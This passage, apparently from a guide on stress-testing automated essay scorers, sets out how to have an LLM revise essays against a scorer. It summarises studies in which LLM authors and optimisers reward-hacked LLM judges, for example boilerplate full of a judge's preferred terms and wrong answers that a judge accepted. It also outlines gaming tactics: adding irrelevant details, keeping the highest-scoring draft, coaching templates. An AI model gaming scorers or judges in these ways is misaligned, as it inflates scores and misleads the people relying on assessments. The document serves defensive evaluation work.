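Finally, no rewrite removes reasons without changing the style a little. Evidence contains names, numbers and concrete nouns, while filler tends to be abstract, so a scorer that gives the developed essay a higher score might be responding to those words. To check, the tester can add a third version, in which the empty essay gets names and figures that support nothing, such as a survey showing that most schools have students with phones. If the scorer gives this version the same 5 as the developed essay, it is rewarding the details and not the reasoning, and a gamer can exploit this just by asking an LLM to add more details.

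## Letting an LLM revise against the scorer

The essays in the paired test are finished before they are scored. But a student with an LLM and a practice service can submit an essay, give the score to the LLM and ask for a better version, as often as the service allows. A tester can imitate this by having an LLM write an essay and revise it after each score from the defended scorer, for a set number of rounds. Human raters then score the versions blind and in shuffled order, and no rater sees two versions of the same essay.

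Letting an LLM revise essays against the scorer is the strongest practical test of a defense, because the scorer's responses guide the attack and the tester doesn't have to guess which weakness a writer would find.

### The sign of failure

The defense has failed if revision raises the machine score while the human score stays level or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. A higher machine score alone doesn't show it, because revision often improves an essay. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 354 students in which those whose teaching assistants worked from AI suggestions wrote better revisions than those who got purely human feedback.

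If $S_t$ is the scorer's score after $t$ rounds and $H_t$ is the raters' score,

$$\text{growth in inflation} = (S_t - S_0) - (H_t - H_0)$$

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests subtracting the starting gap in this way, to separate a scorer that was too generous from the beginning from one that optimisation has exploited. The two scores should also be reported separately, as these made-up cases show:

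| Effect of revision | Scorer, first and last version | Raters, first and last version | Growth in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay improved | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 0 |
| Only the machine score improved | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 2 |
| The essay got worse and kept its score | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| None, but the scorer was always generous | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 0 |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from outside essay scoring that fits the second row. An automatic optimiser rewrote an AI system's instructions to get better marks from an LLM judge, and ended up wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. According to Wahi, the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

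### Five rounds with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of an LLM, the judge, gave written feedback and scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions, depth, details, style and overall quality. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

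They did this with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the author and the judge either one or three previous rounds each, which makes four settings and 92 series of essays per model. A separate "offline" judge, using the same LLM, scored each essay without access to the conversation, and its scores were not passed to the author.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators to provide the human scores. All had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and all had passed a trial round. Three annotators scored each essay with the same rubric as the LLMs, and no annotator saw two essays from the same series. The two models produced 920 rewritten essays, so the annotators gave 2,760 ratings, or about 120 each. Because there were only 23 original essays, the annotators must have read several rewrites of the same original from different series. This familiarity may have affected their ratings,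 though the shuffling should have spread the effect over all rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores dropped while the judge's stayed high. Conventions, which covers grammar and punctuation, was the only trait on which both sets of scores kept rising. The human scores for depth, details and style either stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

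In one printed example, a student's essay describes how he learned to lead a school choral speaking team. The GPT-3.5 judge asked for more reflection on how the experience had shaped his leadership. The author added two sentences at the end, the second ending with "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration." The judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9 and its details score from 8 to 9, although the new sentences contain no details. In the next round the author returned the same text unchanged, and the judge lowered the two scores to 8 and 7, so some of the movement in a judge's scores is noise.

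The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its judge also gave higher scores than the humans did in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though they tested only two models, both far weaker than current ones.

### Why the offline judge matters

The experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that revising an essay against an LLM judge can make the judge's scores diverge from human scores, even when nobody intends to cheat. They told the author to edit the essay, not to trick the judge.

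But the offline GPT-3.5 judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. It was the same model with the same rubric, so the inflation depended on the conversation. An exam scorer, like the offline judge, usually reads only the finished essay, so the result doesn't show that an LLM's revisions would fool an exam scorer.

The gap seems to have depended on shared history. It was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though each setting had only 23 original essays, so the test could have missed a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way.

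The offline judge also faced an easier test than a practice service would, because its scores never guided the revisions, so the author could not fit the essay to them. A practice service scores each draft afresh, and the writer revises to raise that score. Pan and colleagues' author also kept revising the latest version even if its score had fallen, whereas someone gaming the scorer would go back to the highest-scoring one.

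### Newer loops without human ratings

A literature search found no later study that used either a newer LLM or a trained scorer and had blind raters score an essay at every round of revision, though one may exist. Several recent studies use part of this design.

The closest study, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), had Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight LLM, review 984 research papers and edit them in response over ten rounds. The reviewer read each version afresh, an arrangement that Pan and colleagues did not test. With only cosmetic edits allowed, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. When Hatzel and colleagues rescored unedited papers, 27% went up and 28% went down, so most of the 36% could have been chance. Still, the share of papers that rose minus the share that fell was 14 percentage points with editing and −1 without it, which means that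 revision can slightly raise scores from an LLM judge that reads each version afresh. Allowing the editor to fabricate evidence did not work better, as 36% rose and 28% fell. No people reviewed the edited papers, so some of the gains may reflect clearer writing.

There is less evidence for trained scorers. In *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback*, Ramancauskas and Ramancauske (2025) built a practice service for an English exam around DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on human-scored essays. They revised 30 essays once each in five simulated styles, from light corrections to restructuring. The mean score rose by 0.06 bands on the exam's nine-band scale. The scorer's average error on unseen essays was 0.67 bands, 11 times that gain, and no human rated the revised essays. Because the study tested only one round of revision with honest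 feedback, it provides little evidence about the effect of a hundred rounds of gaming.

Training an LLM against a judge is a stronger form of optimisation than asking it to revise. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a model trained this way learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first cut the rate of wrongly accepted answers from 0.719 to 0.012. That remedy suits questions with one correct answer, which essay questions do not have.

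### How many queries, and what the scorer returns

The tester should allow as many queries (requests to the scorer) as the chosen attacker could make. In *The Brand War*, a classroom writing game in Taiwan, 29 students could each submit a draft to GPT-4.1 up to five times (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Five queries is a realistic limit for one student, but a coach or the maker of a gaming tool might use hundreds.

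More rounds of revision don't always produce a stronger attack, because the text can deteriorate. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM that edited arguments over 11 rounds, until the share that a classifier accepted as appropriate stopped changing. Fluency fell notably over those rounds. The tester should save every version, since the best one for a gamer may come from an intermediate round.

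The feedback should also be the same type that the real service gives. The Brand War game returned scores for content, mechanics and structure without advice on how to revise, while Pan and colleagues' judge gave comments as well. Comments identify what to change, which may lead to real improvement, more effective gaming, or both. A single score gives less information, but an LLM can still try several changes and keep those that raise it. Scores with decimals make this easier because they show small gains that rounding would hide. If the service also tells writers when a filter has flagged their essay, the loop should include that message.

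The instructions given to the LLM matter as much. To test for content-poor text, the tester can start from the empty essays of the paired test and forbid the LLM to add reasons or evidence. For another group of essays, the tester can simply tell the LLM to raise the score. The raters' marks will show whether the LLM followed the first instruction and how much the essays improved under the second.

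### Two controls

An LLM's essay would improve somewhat through revision even without the scorer. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven LLMs write data science projects and grade their own and each other's work. The average grade rose from 58% to 73% after two revisions guided by a grader's comments, and to 65% after two revisions with no feedback. Revision alone therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain. An essay test needs the same control, in which the LLM revises equally often but never sees a score.

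The second control is to score unchanged essays repeatedly. In Alexander's study, about half of the score changes between rounds were no bigger than the differences between one grader's repeated marks for the same project. Such noise can look like successful gaming. Suppose ten drafts all deserve the same score, and the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.46 points too high on average, purely by chance. The tester should therefore rescore the highest-scoring draft and report only the new score. Scorers that always give the same text the same score don't have this problem.

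### From a copy to the real scorer

An attacker who can't query the real scorer can run the loop on a copy and submit only the final essay to the real one. Pan and colleagues' offline judge was a small test of this kind, and the inflation did not transfer. The tester can measure transfer as a fraction:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{growth in inflation on the real scorer}}{\text{growth in inflation on the copy}}$$

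If revision raises inflation by 1.2 points on the copy and 0.3 on the real scorer, a quarter of the increase has transferred. The tester must choose the final version by the copy's score alone, because the attacker wouldn't see the real scorer's scores.

Copies of the scorer differ in quality, so several are worth trying. For a fine-tuned scorer, one copy could be the same type of model trained on ASAP. For an LLM with a rubric, the copies could include the same LLM in a new session and a different LLM with the same rubric. The choice of attacking LLM may matter as well. In Alexander's study, LLMs scored their own final projects an average of about nine points higher out of 100 than the other LLMs did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own work 37 points higher, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. A tester who uses only one LLM as the writer could easily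 miss the pairing of writer and scorer that inflates scores most.

### Plotting inflation against queries

A single figure for inflation depends on when the tester stopped. A curve shows how much protection the defense gives at each budget. In this made-up example, the tester ran a separate attack on each scorer, starting from the same weak essays:

| Queries | Undefended scorer | Raters | Inflation | Defended scorer | Raters | Inflation |
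|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The defense looks nearly perfect at five queries but has lost most of its value by 100. It would protect a service that enforces a limit of five attempts per writer. Wahi points out that such curves vary in shape, and human quality may keep improving, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. The tester therefore can't predict the last row from the first two.

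Human ratings are needed only at the chosen budgets. With 50 starting essays, four budgets, two scorers and two ratings each, that makes 800 ratings, which would take about 67 hours at five minutes per rating.

The average score at each revision budget has to include every essay, even those whose revision ended early. In the Brand War results, the average GPT-4.1 score rose almost 16 points, from 65.6 on the first attempt to 81.3 on the fifth, but 19 students made a first attempt and only three made a fifth. The average gain from first to last attempt across all 19 was 3.7 points, counting the eight who made only one attempt as zero. The instructor graded only the final drafts, so it's impossible to tell whether inflation grew across attempts.

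A developer may hope to predict the curve from human ratings already on file. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do this for gentle selection. They take a set of rated texts and give more weight to those with high machine scores. The strength of the selection, $d$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when all texts count equally and grows as the weight shifts to a few. For small $d$,

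$$\text{change in human score} \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

Here $A$ depends on how closely the machine and human scores move together, and $B$ shows whether the benefit levels off or speeds up as selection gets stronger. Two scorers with the same overall agreement can have different values of $B$, so agreement alone doesn't predict the effect of optimisation.

Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts up to $d = 0.10$. Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts gives a $d$ of up to $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that Wahi cites. This bound is 0.19 for two drafts and 3.6 for 100. Their tests therefore covered only weaker selection than choosing the better of two drafts. The forecasts also assume a fixed set of texts, while an LLM keeps writing new ones.

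### A new attack after every change

If the developer uses the essays that got through to repair the defense, those essays become another fixed set of examples. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found that two guards caught about 95% of familiar attempts to manipulate LLM graders but did worse on unfamiliar kinds, with one guard catching fewer than 7%.

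The tester should therefore run the whole loop again after each repair, with the LLM starting afresh and knowing what changed. Eventually the developer has to freeze the defense, and the published result should come from a final attack on that frozen version. If that attack succeeds and the developer repairs the defense again, the published result no longer describes the scorer in use.

Repairs may also help less each time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a scorer on new human ratings slows the growth of the gap, but by less with each round.

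### Candidates who can't query the exam scorer

A testing program can object that exam candidates get only one attempt, so a curve that starts to rise at 20 queries seems irrelevant.

Some practice services use the same program as the exam, which weakens this objection. The GRE site that Perelman tested was one of them. A cap on attempts helps less than it appears to, because 20 classmates with five attempts each have 100 between them.

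A coach can also use 100 queries to develop one template and teach it to 1,000 candidates, each of whom submits a single essay. Pearson found that test takers switch to new templates when a filter detects the old ones.

The objection is still partly right, because the attack can weaken at each step. The practice scorer may differ from the exam scorer, the exam question will probably be new, and candidates will misremember parts of the template. A tester can measure these losses with the two-stage attack described earlier. First, the LLM develops a template by querying the practice scorer on, say, 20 questions. Volunteers then use the template from memory on ten questions that were not given to the LLM, and the tester compares the inflation in these essays with the inflation in essays the same volunteers wrote without a template. If there is no difference, the defense is good enough against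 that template in a supervised exam, even if the full loop defeats it on coursework.
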